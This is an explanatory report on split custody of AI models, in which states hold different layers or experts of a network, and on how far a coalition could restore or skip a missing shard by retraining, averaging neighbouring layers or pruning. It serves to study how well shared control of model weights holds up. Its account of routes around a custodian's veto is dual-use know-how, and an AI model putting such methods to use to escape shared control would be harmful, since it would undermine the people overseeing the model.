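# Splitting a neural network's layers among custodians, and recovering the missing weights

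## How a model can be divided among custodians

Split custody of an AI model is an arrangement in which several parties each hold part of one neural network, so that none of them can run it without the others. Companies or research institutes could use it, but the main case of interest is several states that have built a model together and do not trust one another with all of it. Each party is a custodian, and the part it holds is its shard. A network is a long list of numbers, called weights, and someone who has most of them can try to make up for the rest by further training. A missing shard is a real obstacle if this takes nearly as much computing as building the model from nothing, but it gives little protection if it takes a thousandth as much.

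*Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) proposed dividing a model among custodians because the alternatives required too much computation. Cryptography already offered two ways for several parties to control a computation jointly: homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and secure multiparty computation, in which each party works on fragments that are meaningless on their own. The computational overhead was more than a thousandfold for homomorphic encryption and more than 24-fold for multiparty computation, which ruled both out for training a large network. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) still put the slowdown of the best encrypted methods at about a hundredfold, and noted that there was little work on splitting.

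### What joint projects would share

Smaller states gained another reason to want a model of their own in the summer of 2026. On 2 June Anthropic opened Claude Mythos 5, a model with advanced cybersecurity skills, to European bodies including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Ten days later the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, and it lifted the order on 1 July. In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey (2026) conclude that mid-sized economies should pool computing power, energy, talent and data, train frontier models together, and share the costs, access and key decisions. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) makes a similar case on the grounds that about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity is under American control.

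Members of such a partnership would have guaranteed access to its models, but they would have a new reason to worry about one another. The state hosting the data centres could seize the finished model. Any state with a full copy could run it in secret, retrain it for purposes the others reject, or lose it to thieves. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey do not discuss who would hold the model. Several other authors propose ways to share control, though they differ considerably in what they would divide.

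Voting is the most familiar way to share control of a model. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) uses Intelsat as its precedent. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set up that organisation in 1964 to own a global satellite system. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI as good as the best humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work.) The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and under the interim agreements its share could not fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed a further 12.5% from other members, which required some European votes. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but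 not block them for good. Voting worked for satellites, but a voting rule cannot stop a member that already has the model on its own computers from using it without the others' approval.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note that proposes physical safeguards in addition to voting rules. The project would have nine founding members, with the United States holding 52% of the votes. It would encrypt the model, give parts to each founder, and allow decryption only when two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, agree. Leaders of every founding state would also have access to switches that shut down the project's data centres. Both measures are meant to guard against the United States taking full control once the model exists. A footnote in the newsletter edition,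 *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests using Shamir's secret sharing for the decryption rule, which divides a secret so that a set number of shares recovers it and fewer reveal nothing. The author calls the note work in progress and has since become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable.

Other proposals would divide authority over the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes AI chips in a tamper-proof enclosure with an added processor that enforces rules. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could write those rules, and one rule might be that a model decrypts only on named devices. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a related proposal in which each training run would need a licence approved by all or a majority of a set of governments. Nobody has built a prototype, and it is unclear what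 should happen when one of the signatories does not respond. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) instead describes a jointly bought cluster whose finished model might go undivided to licensed bodies in the member states, which could adapt it and sell access at home.

None of these plans for joint ownership has members hold different layers of the network. The closest proposal comes from work on arms-control-style verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes "bottlenecked, distributed inference", in which an internationally monitored data centre performs a small but indispensable part of the computation, such as a single layer, while most of the computation happens elsewhere. This is meant to ensure that inspectors know whenever the model runs, and the paper estimates that it could be feasible in one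 to five years. The proposal does not involve joint ownership, but the same mechanism would work for it.

One reason to divide a model's layers among states is that every use of the model would then need every state's participation. Under a decryption rule, six governments consent once, and a data centre then has a usable copy. Its operator can keep running that copy without consulting anyone, unless the hardware or a shutdown switch prevents it.

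### Weights, layers and activations

A network's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learns in training, and together they determine its behaviour. Possessing them matters because training is the expensive part. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) describes a theft scenario in which someone who acquires the weights can, in some cases, use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train.

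A network applies its weights in a sequence of steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, uses its own weights to compute a new list, and passes that list to the next layer. These intermediate lists are called activations. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, but the activations change.

Current large language models follow a design called the transformer. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a table turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers. In each layer, an attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, an output step converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token.

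What makes transformers awkward to divide is a feature called the residual connection. A layer does not replace the list it receives. It computes a correction and adds it:

x_new = x + f(x)

where x is the list that arrives and f is the computation that uses the layer's weights. So the list keeps the same length and format from one end of the network to the other. Take out a layer and f(x) drops to zero, x passes through unchanged, and the remaining layers still receive something in the form they expect. A chain with a missing link comes apart, but a transformer with a missing layer still produces output, perhaps poor and perhaps quite good.

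Many large models also use mixture-of-experts layers, which replace the single feed-forward step with many parallel versions, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. If a layer has 64 experts and the router picks 4, each token uses a sixteenth of the expert weights, but the operator must store all of them. Training alone determines which tokens go to each expert, so an expert need not correspond to a subject.

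Training from scratch starts with random weights and adjusts them a little at a time as the network processes enormous quantities of text. Fine-tuning continues training from existing weights, and it usually takes far less computation because most of what the model needs is already in them. A custodian who wants to replace a missing shard starts somewhere between these two cases, with good weights for part of the network and random ones for the rest.

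### Three ways to cut

The simplest way for three states, A, B and C, to divide a 90-layer model is by consecutive layers: A takes layers 1 to 30, B takes 31 to 60, and C takes 61 to 90. Engineers already do something similar inside data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) observes that every frontier training run now spreads over many processors. One standard technique assigns successive blocks of layers to successive machines.

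A second possibility is to split every layer, so that each state holds a third of the weights of layer 1, a third of layer 2, and so on. Martic and colleagues call restoring a missing third horizontal completion and expect it to be easy. They reason by analogy with dropout, a training technique that switches off random units at each step so that the network learns to manage without any particular one, but they ran no experiment to test this. The analogy applies to a language model only to the extent that something in its training had the same effect.

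Finally, a mixture-of-experts model can be divided by its experts, with each state holding some of the experts in every layer. But every token also needs the attention weights and the routers. If all three states keep copies of these, each can run the model with only its own third of the experts, though perhaps badly. A state that withdrew its experts would therefore degrade the model for the others but could not stop them from running it.

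The three methods also differ in how much distance slows them down. Suppose a message takes 30 milliseconds to travel between two of the states. Under the cut by layers, each new token needs three messages, from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A with the result. These take 90 milliseconds, which limits the model to about eleven tokens a second before any time for computing. That is tolerable for a person reading the answer. The usual way of slicing a transformer requires the machines to combine their partial results twice in each of the 90 layers, or 180 times per token, which adds 5.4 seconds of delay. Sharing by expert does little better, because a router that picks 4 experts from three roughly equal holdings will nearly always pick at least one from abroad, which requires a round trip in almost every layer. Only the cut by consecutive layers looks practical for everyday use across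 borders, at least with networks as they are built now.

### A joint run

Under that cut, when a user in state A types a question, A's computers turn the words into lists of numbers, run layers 1 to 30, and send the resulting activations to B. If each list has 10,000 numbers of two bytes each, that is 20 kilobytes per token, a trivial load for an international cable. B runs layers 31 to 60 and sends its own activations to C. C runs the last thirty layers, picks the next token and returns it to A, and the process repeats with the answer one token longer. A reply of a few paragraphs takes several hundred rounds. If B disconnects partway through, C has no input and the reply stops.

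Training can work the same way, except that information must also pass back to the earlier layers. Martic and colleagues describe a two-party version in which Alice holds the first layer, Bob holds the others, and neither ever sees the other's weights. Alice runs her layer on the training data and sends Bob the activations. Bob finishes the computation, measures the error, and works backwards through his layers to find how each weight should change. He then sends Alice the gradients, which measure how her layer contributed to the error, and she uses them to update it.

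If the partners train the model in one place and divide it afterwards, they must trust the host to delete its copy, which they can hardly check. Training across several sites does not in itself solve this. Google trained Gemini Ultra on clusters in more than one data centre, but it divided the model within clusters and the data between them, so the weights were never spread over distant sites as split custody requires. It is safer to divide the weights among the partners from the first step of training. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) makes this a design rule for commercial networks of volunteers and investors. Each participant handles one stage, and the whole model exists only while they cooperate, since anyone who assembled it could leave and sell access alone. Even then, a participant may disguise its identity and collect different stages over time, and states have intelligence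 services that can do this.

In such a run, A sees the question and C sees the answer, but B sees only activations, so B can refuse to take part but has little idea what it is refusing. A monitored data centre that holds one middle layer has the same problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that the other sites also send the centre all the text, and that the centre repeat a small fraction of the full computation to check that the text and activations match. Those checks require the complete model, which custodians in a joint project are not supposed to have.

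### What the scheme promises, and against whom

Split custody is meant to ensure that no state can run the model alone and that each state can veto its use. The veto is harder to guarantee. Suppose states A, B and C each hold a third of the layers. A state that defects alone lacks the other two thirds, which may well be enough to stop it. But B's veto works only if A and C together cannot run the model without B. The attacker to assume is therefore a coalition of all custodians but one, who pool their shards in breach of the agreement.

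It would be optimistic to assume that this coalition lacks anything except B's weights. Its members helped to train the model, so they have the data and the code, and they have their own data centres. DeepMind's 2018 test of retraining a missing layer also assumed that the adversary had everything but the missing weights. The coalition may also have records from the model's ordinary operation. A sent B every input to B's layers, and C received every output. If both kept records, they have a large collection of examples of the computation they lack, and could train a substitute to imitate it. The substitute's weights need not resemble B's, as long as the model performs as well as before.

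A shard differs from a share in Shamir's scheme. When six shares are required, any five reveal nothing about the secret, but a custodian who obtains sixty of a model's ninety layers has that much of the trained model in working order.

It is harder to estimate how much compute the coalition would use. Research on preventing misuse of openly released models mostly considers attackers with less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, but a government breaking a treaty might be willing to use more than the original training run did. The need for secrecy could limit it to much less, perhaps around 1% again, depending on how closely the other parties watch its data centres.

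## DeepMind's 2018 test of retraining a missing layer

Martic and colleagues at DeepMind set out to measure how much computing a coalition would need to replace a missing shard. They called this the model completion problem. Someone holds part of a trained network, along with all its training data or, for an agent that learned by playing a game, a working copy of the game. They wanted to know how much more training it would take to restore the network's original performance.

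DeepMind's researchers trained a model, replaced the weights of one layer with random numbers, and counted the training steps until the model performed as it had before. They did this with two image classifiers and three game-playing agents. In the image classifiers, restoring one layer took about 40% of the original training. That figure overstates the obstacle a coalition would face, partly because of how the team scheduled the retraining.

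### Training without a complete copy

The experiments were meant to show how secure the training arrangement between Alice and Bob is, in which she holds the first layer and he holds the rest. In symbols, for an input x with the correct answer y, Alice uses her weights θ_A to compute the activations h that she sends to Bob:

h = f_A(x; θ_A)

Bob compares the network's answer with y to get an error L, and sends back ∂L/∂h, which is how much the error would change if each number in h changed slightly. Alice then finds the gradient for her own weights with the chain rule:

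∂L/∂θ_A = ∂L/∂h · ∂h/∂θ_A

Bob has supplied the first factor. The second depends only on Alice's layer, so she can compute it without knowing anything about his.

Each message is only as large as h, and the arrangement adds no arithmetic to ordinary training, so it can scale to networks far too large for encrypted computation. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* points out that SplitNN, also from 2018, divides networks in a similar way to keep training data private.

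The protocol does not prevent either custodian from training a replacement for the other's layers, so its security depends on how hard the replacement is to train.

### The formula for completion cost

Let C_scratch(α) be the number of training steps that the original run took to reach a fraction α of the model's final performance. Let C_completion(α) be the number of steps that a repair takes to reach the same level. The completion cost, which Martic and colleagues call MC-hardness, is the ratio of the two:

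completion cost(α) = C_completion(α) / C_scratch(α)

A completion cost of 1 means that the surviving weights did not reduce the training needed, and a completion cost of 0 means that the damaged model already performs at the required level. If the original run took 100,000 steps to reach full performance and the repair takes 40,000, the completion cost at α = 1 is 0.4. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the repair would cost about $400 million, provided that each repair step costs as much as an original training step.

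The threshold α matters because a damaged network usually regains most of its ability quickly and the rest slowly. The relevant value is α = 1 for a coalition that wants a model as good as the original, and lower for one that would accept a somewhat worse model. Lowering α reduces the number of repair steps, but it also shrinks the ratio's denominator, because the original run reached the lower level earlier. The ratio can therefore rise as α falls.

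Every completion cost in the 2018 paper is an upper bound on the least effort needed to restore the missing layer, because an experiment can only show that a particular method works with a certain amount of effort, and a better method may always turn up. A state that relies on its shard for a veto needs a lower bound, which no experiment can provide.

### Four ways to retrain

The team tried four retraining procedures, all of which begin by filling the missing layer with random numbers. The simplest is joint retraining, in which every weight in the network can change from the first step. But the random layer's output is useless at first, which causes large errors, and correcting them can damage weights that were already good.

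Protective retraining tries to avoid this by letting the new layer change quickly while the surviving weights change slowly or not at all. Another procedure gives the replacement layer more weights than the lost one had, since larger networks are often easier to train. The last procedure uses the surviving layers to choose the scale of the new layer's random starting weights, so that its outputs are a plausible size for the layers that follow.

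These are sensible methods, but limited to what a research team could try in a single project. None of them uses recordings of the missing layer's input and output activations, which a coalition of former partners would probably have.

### Results for image classifiers

The two classifiers were AlexNet, a 2012 network with eight layers of weights, and ResNet50, a 2015 network with fifty layers and residual connections. Both learned to sort photographs from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled pictures, into a thousand categories.

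Restoring one AlexNet layer to full performance (α = 1) took between 0.39 and 0.44 of the original training, depending on the layer. For ResNet50 the range was 0.34 to 0.36, nearly as high even though one layer is a much smaller part of ResNet50 than of AlexNet.

At α = 0.9, some ResNet50 layers had a cost of only 0.02 to 0.15 with protective retraining, while the cost with joint retraining was as high as 0.39. The original run lasted 60,000 batches (a batch is the group of images processed in one step), so a cost of 0.02 means at most 1,200 batches. Most of what ResNet50 had learned was still usable with one layer scrambled, and nearly all the retraining went into regaining the last tenth of its performance.

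Martic and colleagues also concluded that the number of missing weights had little effect on the compute needed to recover them, and that the type and position of the layer mattered more. AlexNet is a good test of this because its layers differ so much in size. In the standard design, the first layer has about 35,000 weights and the largest has about 37 million. Every training step adjusts all the weights at once, so a large layer does not need more steps just because of its size. It needs enough steps to relearn its function, and the surviving layers help by fixing its inputs and the outputs it must produce. On this evidence, a state that holds a third of the weights does not necessarily provide a third of the protection.

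### Did the learning rate set the 40%?

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. Engineers usually start with a high rate, which makes fast but rough progress, and cut it at set points later in the run. Performance often jumps just after a cut, because smaller steps let the weights settle. A network being repaired may therefore regain its old performance soon after a cut, and the number of steps it took would then mainly reflect when the researchers scheduled that cut.

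The schedules in the paper's appendix fit this explanation closely. The fourth column below gives the ratios calculated from the schedules alone, and the last column gives the completion costs the team measured.

| Network and threshold | Cut during retraining | Point in original training | Ratio | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, α = 0.9 | batch 30,000 | first cut, batch 60,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 for every layer |
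| AlexNet, α = 1 | batch 45,000 | end of run, batch 120,000 | 0.375 | 0.39 to 0.44 |
| ResNet50, α = 1 | batch 20,000 | end of run, batch 60,000 | 0.33 | 0.34 to 0.36 |

The top row is the most informative. Eight layers of such different sizes all needing exactly half the original training is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it would be expected if the original network and every repaired one crossed the threshold at their first cut. In the other two rows, the amounts of retraining are slightly above the ratio, which would fit recovery shortly after a cut.

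The schedule appears to have set these figures, but this is an inference from the numbers that Martic and colleagues do not make. If so, the 40% is a poor measure of how hard the layers were to restore. An earlier cut might have restored the networks with much less training, or it might have left them stuck below their old performance, in which case the long wait was necessary. The ratio also depends on the original run, since a more efficient one would have raised it. Repeating the experiment with several schedules for both the original training and the repair would settle the question.

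The inference also weakens the finding about size, because a scheduled cut that made all eight AlexNet layers recover at the same moment would have hidden any difference between large and small layers. This doubt applies less to the low ResNet50 costs at α = 0.9. Even the cost of 0.15 amounts to at most 9,000 batches, so those layers recovered well before the cut at 20,000.

A final limit on the 40% figure works in the opposite direction, because the team reset only one layer at a time, while a shard in split custody might contain dozens. Restoring thirty layers should take more retraining than restoring one, but how much more can't be determined from the 2018 results.

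### Why game-playing agents were harder to repair

The other three networks used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by acting and receiving rewards. A3C and Rainbow played Atari video games. IMPALA, which collects experience from many copies of its environment at once, learned in DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional mazes and puzzles.

Martic and colleagues concluded that these agents were harder to complete than the image classifiers, because whoever repairs an agent lacks its trajectories, the record of what it saw and did once it was well trained. Suppose an agent has learned to clear the first three levels of a game, and someone scrambles one of its layers so that it now loses within seconds. The repairer has a copy of the game, but the damaged agent can only generate experience of playing the first level badly. It has to relearn each level before it can reach the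 next. An image classifier does not have this problem, because its training photographs are the same however badly it performs.

Rainbow made it possible to test the explanation because it learns repeatedly from a replay buffer, a large store of its recent play. An intact buffer gives the repairer the trained agent's trajectories, whereas with an empty one the damaged agent must start collecting again. The team tried both and found Rainbow easier to restore with its buffer intact, which supports the idea that the data, rather than the network, made recovery harder in reinforcement learning.

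A3C's upper layers were exceptions to this rule. The difficulty of restoring them was only 0.11 to 0.33 at α = 1, lower than for any layer of either image classifier. This may be because the lower layers, which recognise what is on the screen, were still intact, so the upper layers only had to relearn which moves to make.

For a jointly owned language model, the replay buffer is the most relevant part of these results. Developers now usually train language models on text first, then with reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming. By the reasoning of the 2018 test, a coalition would need a lot of computation to repeat the second stage only if it had no record of the trained model's answers. Custodians who have used the model together for a year would have a great many of these answers.

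### Later experiments of the same kind

No one appears to have published an exact repetition of this test on a language model. Repeating it would mean resetting some layers of a trained model, restoring them with several methods and schedules, and dividing the compute used by the compute needed to train the same model from scratch. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* called in 2024 for more proofs of concept and for evaluations of how well splitting works. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 cover parts of the question, though they were mostly done for other purposes.

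The study closest in design again uses small image classifiers, but with more than one layer missing. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) considers thieves who measure a chip's power consumption to work out a model's weights layer by layer, starting from the input. Deeper layers require exponentially more measurements, so such a thief would recover only the lower layers of a large network. The team kept the layers it had recovered in simulation, filled the rest with random numbers, and retrained the networks on up to 50,000 labelled pictures. It counted how many pictures each network needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original accuracy. For VGG-11, which scored 92.78%, that threshold corresponds to an α of about 0.99.

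In all three networks tested, the largest with 21 layers, having more of the original layers substantially reduced the number of pictures needed. This is evidence, which the 2018 design could not provide, that larger shards protect better. But the team measured labelled data rather than computation, and a coalition that helped to train the model would already have all the data. The result therefore doesn't show how much computation such a coalition would need to complete the model.

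For language models, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Small LLMs*. They trained a 32-layer model with the design of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on 200 billion tokens. Then they removed 16 consecutive layers, chosen so that removing them would do the least harm, and trained the remaining 16 on another 50 billion tokens. For comparison, they trained the same 16-layer network from random weights, once on 50 billion tokens and once on 250 billion. In the table, perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and accuracy is the average over eight question-answering tests.

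| Start of the 16-layer model | Tokens of training from there | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 trained layers | 50 billion | 9.41 | 64.4% |
| Random weights | 50 billion | 10.77 | 60.7% |
| Random weights | 250 billion | 9.01 | 66.2% |

The model that began with trained layers ended with performance between that of the two models that began with random weights. Matching it from scratch would therefore take between 50 billion and 250 billion tokens, which puts the completion cost between 0.2 and 1. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale gives a rough estimate of 0.3. This is close to the 2018 figures, although here half the network was missing instead of a single layer.

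The resemblance to a coalition's situation is only partial. Xu and colleagues did not rebuild the missing 16 layers, so they measured the training needed to match a model about half the size, whereas a coalition would want the original model back. They also chose the layers whose removal did least damage, but a coalition has to do without whichever layers the absent state holds. Their comparison is more reliable than the 2018 one in one respect. Each run had its own full learning-rate schedule, with the rate falling gradually towards the end, and the team tried five maximum rates for each, so no single scheduled cut in the rate could determine the outcome.

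In the same experiments, the advantage of starting from trained weights was much smaller when only 8 or 4 of the 32 layers were left, and it had practically vanished with 2. If three custodians split such a model, each would hold 10 or 11 layers, and any two would hold 21 or 22. This suggests that one custodian defecting alone would get limited help from its shard, while two defecting together would start with more than the half of the model that saved Xu and colleagues a good deal of training.

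*Small LLMs* also reports a test relevant to dividing every layer among the states, a split that Martic and colleagues had expected to be easy to repair. One method, FLAP, keeps all 32 layers but removes some of the attention and feed-forward weights in each, leaving about half the model. After retraining on 50 billion tokens, that model beat a network of the same shape trained from scratch on 250 billion, with a perplexity of 7.97 against 8.82 and an accuracy of 66.5% against 65.1%. Its completion cost was therefore below 0.2. Another method of thinning the layers did worse than training from scratch on 250 billion tokens, so the advantage depends on which weights remain. The results still give some support to the 2018 expectation, and they are a reason to prefer splitting a model between layers rather than within them.

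McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, found a longer-lasting head start. They used 8 of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B to build a recurrent model, which passes its activations through the same four middle layers many times. They trained this model and an identical one that began with random weights on about 120 billion tokens each. The model built from trained layers predicted text worse at first, presumably because its layers were no longer in the arrangement they had been trained in, but it soon overtook the other and stayed ahead. Extending the two curves suggested that the model with random initial weights would not catch up before about 950 billion tokens, and the team thought even that estimate was probably too low. The trained layers were unusually valuable, however, because Meta had used 9 trillion tokens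 to train Llama-3.2-1B, which it had made by cutting down a larger model.

When very little is missing, a language model may need hardly any repair. *No Free Swap* (2026) removed one or three of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and retrained it for 200 steps on short passages, about 25,600 tokens in all. Retraining also adapts a model to the style of the text, so the study retrained the intact model in the same way. Perplexity was then 17.3 for the intact model, 17.6 with one layer missing, and 19.0 with three missing. The study measured this on only 50 passages, so the gap between 17.3 and 17.6 may be partly noise. Still, a state holding one layer, which in AlexNet seemed to account for 40% of the training, would have almost no veto over a model like this.

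*Unextractable Protocol Models* reports the same kind of ratio for a language model, about 0.6 for Llama 3.2-1B, but it addresses a different problem, in which the attacker has every layer but in versions that do not work together.

The 2018 team filled the gap with random numbers, but later work suggests that a coalition could start from something better. *All is Not Lost* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studied computer failures during training that erase a group of consecutive layers. A model with 500 million weights recovered much faster when the gap was filled with a copy of the preceding group instead of random numbers, and averaging the groups on either side worked better still. Residual connections make this possible, and neighbouring layers often do similar work. The models were still in training when they lost the layers, so the experiment does not show how much retraining a finished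 model would need.

The usefulness of averaging depends on how the states divide the layers. It needs a surviving group on each side, so it cannot replace the first or last group, and copying the only neighbour worked badly there. If states A, B and C each hold a third of the model, averaging could only replace B's shard. A and C would hold the beginning and end of the network, which Blagoev and colleagues note function differently from the layers in between, so the average of their shards may be a poor substitute for B's thirty layers.

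## Language models with layers, experts or precision removed

A coalition that lacks one shard can skip the missing layers and run the rest instead of rebuilding the shard, because residual connections carry the activations past the missing layers. If the resulting model works well enough, the coalition can use it with little or no retraining, and the absent state can no longer block its use.

Engineers have collected a lot of evidence on how well language models work with parts removed, because a model with fewer weights needs less memory and fewer chips, which makes it cheaper to run. They have deleted whole layers and whole experts from trained models, which is called pruning, and measured how much ability remains. They have also kept every weight but stored each one with fewer digits.

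### Deleting layers

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, deleted blocks of consecutive layers from seven open models with 2.7 billion to 70 billion weights. They started from the observation that the activations leaving the last of a network's L layers are a sum:

x_L = x_0 + f_1(x_0) + f_2(x_1) + … + f_L(x_{L−1})

Here x_0 is the list that enters the first layer, and each f is one layer's correction. Deleting a few layers removes their terms from a long sum, which may hardly change the total. But it also changes the input to every later layer, because each layer computes its correction from the previous layer's output. The damage should therefore be smallest where a block of layers leaves the activations almost unchanged.

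To find such a block, the team ran sample text through the intact model and measured the angle between the activations entering and leaving every possible block of a given length. They deleted the block with the smallest angle, which usually lay in the deeper part of the network but did not include the final layer. They then briefly fine-tuned the shortened model to repair the join, a step they call healing.

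The main test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on which guessing scores 25%. As more layers were deleted, accuracy stayed nearly flat and then fell suddenly to guessing level. The fall came when 45% to 55% of the layers were gone for the Llama 2 models, and at about 35% for Mistral 7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the Qwen models. On this test, Llama 2 could lose a well-chosen third of its layers with little harm, but Phi-2 and Qwen could not.

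Healing used 164 million or 328 million tokens of web text, at most about a six-thousandth of the more than 2 trillion tokens Llama 2 was trained on. Each experiment fitted on a single graphics processor because the team held the weights at low precision and trained only a small set of added ones.

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, judged each layer separately, by what they call its block influence:

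block influence = 1 − average cosine similarity of the layer's input and output

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so a layer that barely changes the direction of its input scores close to 0. The team deleted about a quarter of the layers, those with the lowest scores, from four models with 7 or 13 billion weights, without retraining. Averaged over 13 tests, the models kept between 85% and 92% of their original scores. The 13-billion-weight Llama 2 lost ten of its forty layers, and its MMLU score fell only from 55.0 to 54.7 according to the paper's results table, though the introduction gives the score after deletion as 52.2.

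The smaller models did far worse on XSum, which asks for a written summary of a news article, than these averages suggest. The smaller Llama 2's score fell from 19.4 to 0.7, and that of the smaller Baichuan2, a mainly Chinese model, fell from 20.8 to 0.04. The 13-billion-weight versions kept more than half their scores. Men and colleagues also tried something closer to what a coalition would do: they filled the gaps in the smaller Llama 2 with small feed-forward networks and retrained it. Its average score rose from 41.2 to 43.2, compared with 47.8 for the intact model, but its XSum score reached only 4.9.

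### Why reasoning suffers more than knowledge

On a multiple-choice test, a model only has to rank a few answers that someone else has written. Deletion does far more harm when the model has to write software or solve long problems, which is probably what a state that breaks a treaty to get a model would want it to do.

Gromov and colleagues already saw this in 2024, when their shortened Llama 2 lost accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, as soon as they deleted any layers. They considered two explanations: that the deeper layers contribute to reasoning, or that small errors build up when a model writes a long answer. To distinguish between them, they had the model write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions. Its score again stayed flat over a range of deletions, which favours the first explanation. The test is weak, though, because the intact model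 scored about 43% this way and about 69% when it answered directly.

Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training and Invariant after Post-Training*, set the weights of one layer at a time to zero in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Most layers mattered little for mathematics, but a few were critical. Zeroing layer 23 in Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 in Llama, reduced accuracy by 60% to 80%. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, the worst loss was 10% to 30%. The critical layers were the same in the base model and in versions that had gone through instruction tuning, distillation or reinforcement learning. A joint project could therefore identify these layers after pre-training and expect them to stay critical.

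Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models* that deleting layers damages arithmetic even when errors cannot build up over a long answer. Deleting some of the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B caused many wrong answers to sums with single-digit results, such as (7 + 5) − 6. After other deletions, a model still wrote fluent code, but its brackets did not match.

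The team then deleted a quarter of the layers from several models and tried to repair them using answers the intact model had written. Llama recovered about 91% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only about 63% on tests that required it to write. In the most favourable trial, the team retrained all the weights on GSM8K's practice problems. Llama's score on the test problems rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before the deletion, and Qwen's rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%. Former partners would also have answers from the intact model, so these results roughly indicate what they could do quickly.

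Models that reason at length are even more fragile. Many models are now trained to write thousands of tokens of working before they answer, and they do better when allowed to write more. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, allowed Qwen3-8B between 512 and 8,192 tokens of working. With one layer removed, the model still improved as the allowance grew. With two or three removed, its scores fell sharply and extra working hardly helped. On AIME 2024, a set of thirty hard competition problems, accuracy was close to zero once a tenth of the layers were gone, while MMLU scores fell only gradually. A second model, s1.1-7B, got stuck in loops after losing one layer, rechecking a step it had already got right or repeating one line.

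Some errors do accumulate in long answers. If a damaged model makes a fatal error on one token in a thousand, it will finish a ten-token answer 99% of the time but a 5,000-token answer less than 1% of the time. Real models recover from some errors, and the single-digit sums show that the layers also have specific functions, so both explanations are probably partly right.

Other evidence suggests that reasoning does not depend especially on the deepest layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found that skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models affected later computation and the output much less than skipping one in the first half. They also found no sign that the models used extra depth to combine the steps of a multi-step question. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) compared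 models trained for long reasoning with ordinary ones and found no significant increase in how much of their depth the reasoning models used. The critical layers that Nepal and colleagues found in Llama were near the middle. In a custody scheme, a state holding the last third of a model would therefore not automatically control its reasoning.

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Shrestha and colleagues claims that the losses are permanent. Wang's team found that fine-tuning on 1,000 and 10,000 worked examples closed part of the gap when two or three layers were missing, but did not restore the benefit of longer reasoning. The team left open whether large-scale retraining would succeed. This would need the original training data, which the team noted few people have, though a coalition of former partners would.

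### Deleting experts from mixture-of-experts models

Most of the weights in a large mixture-of-experts model are in its experts. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, deleted up to half of the experts in every layer without retraining. They ran sample text through the complete model and scored each expert j as follows:

S_j = average of g_j(x) · ‖f_j(x)‖ over the tokens x that the router sent to expert j

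The first factor, g_j(x), is the weight the router gave the expert for that token, and the second is the size of the expert's output. The average covers only the tokens that reached the expert, so an expert the router seldom picks can still score highly if it contributes a lot to those tokens. The team deleted the lowest-scoring experts, and the router then chose among the rest.

Their largest tests included Qwen3-Coder-480B, a programming model with 480 billion weights and 160 experts in each layer. The table shows its scores with half of those experts removed. The last column shows the scores for a simpler rule that kept the experts the router had picked most often.

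| Test | Intact | Half deleted by REAP | Half deleted by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.0% | 52.2% | 0.0% |
| Writing short programs (average of two tests) | 63.6% | 61.9% | 1.0% |
| Using software tools over several turns | 38.0% | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 75.0% | 69.2% | 50.6% |

The two deletions removed the same number of experts from the same network, but one left the model nearly as good at programming as before, while the other left it unable to program at all. A coalition's prospects therefore depend much more on which experts are missing than on how many.

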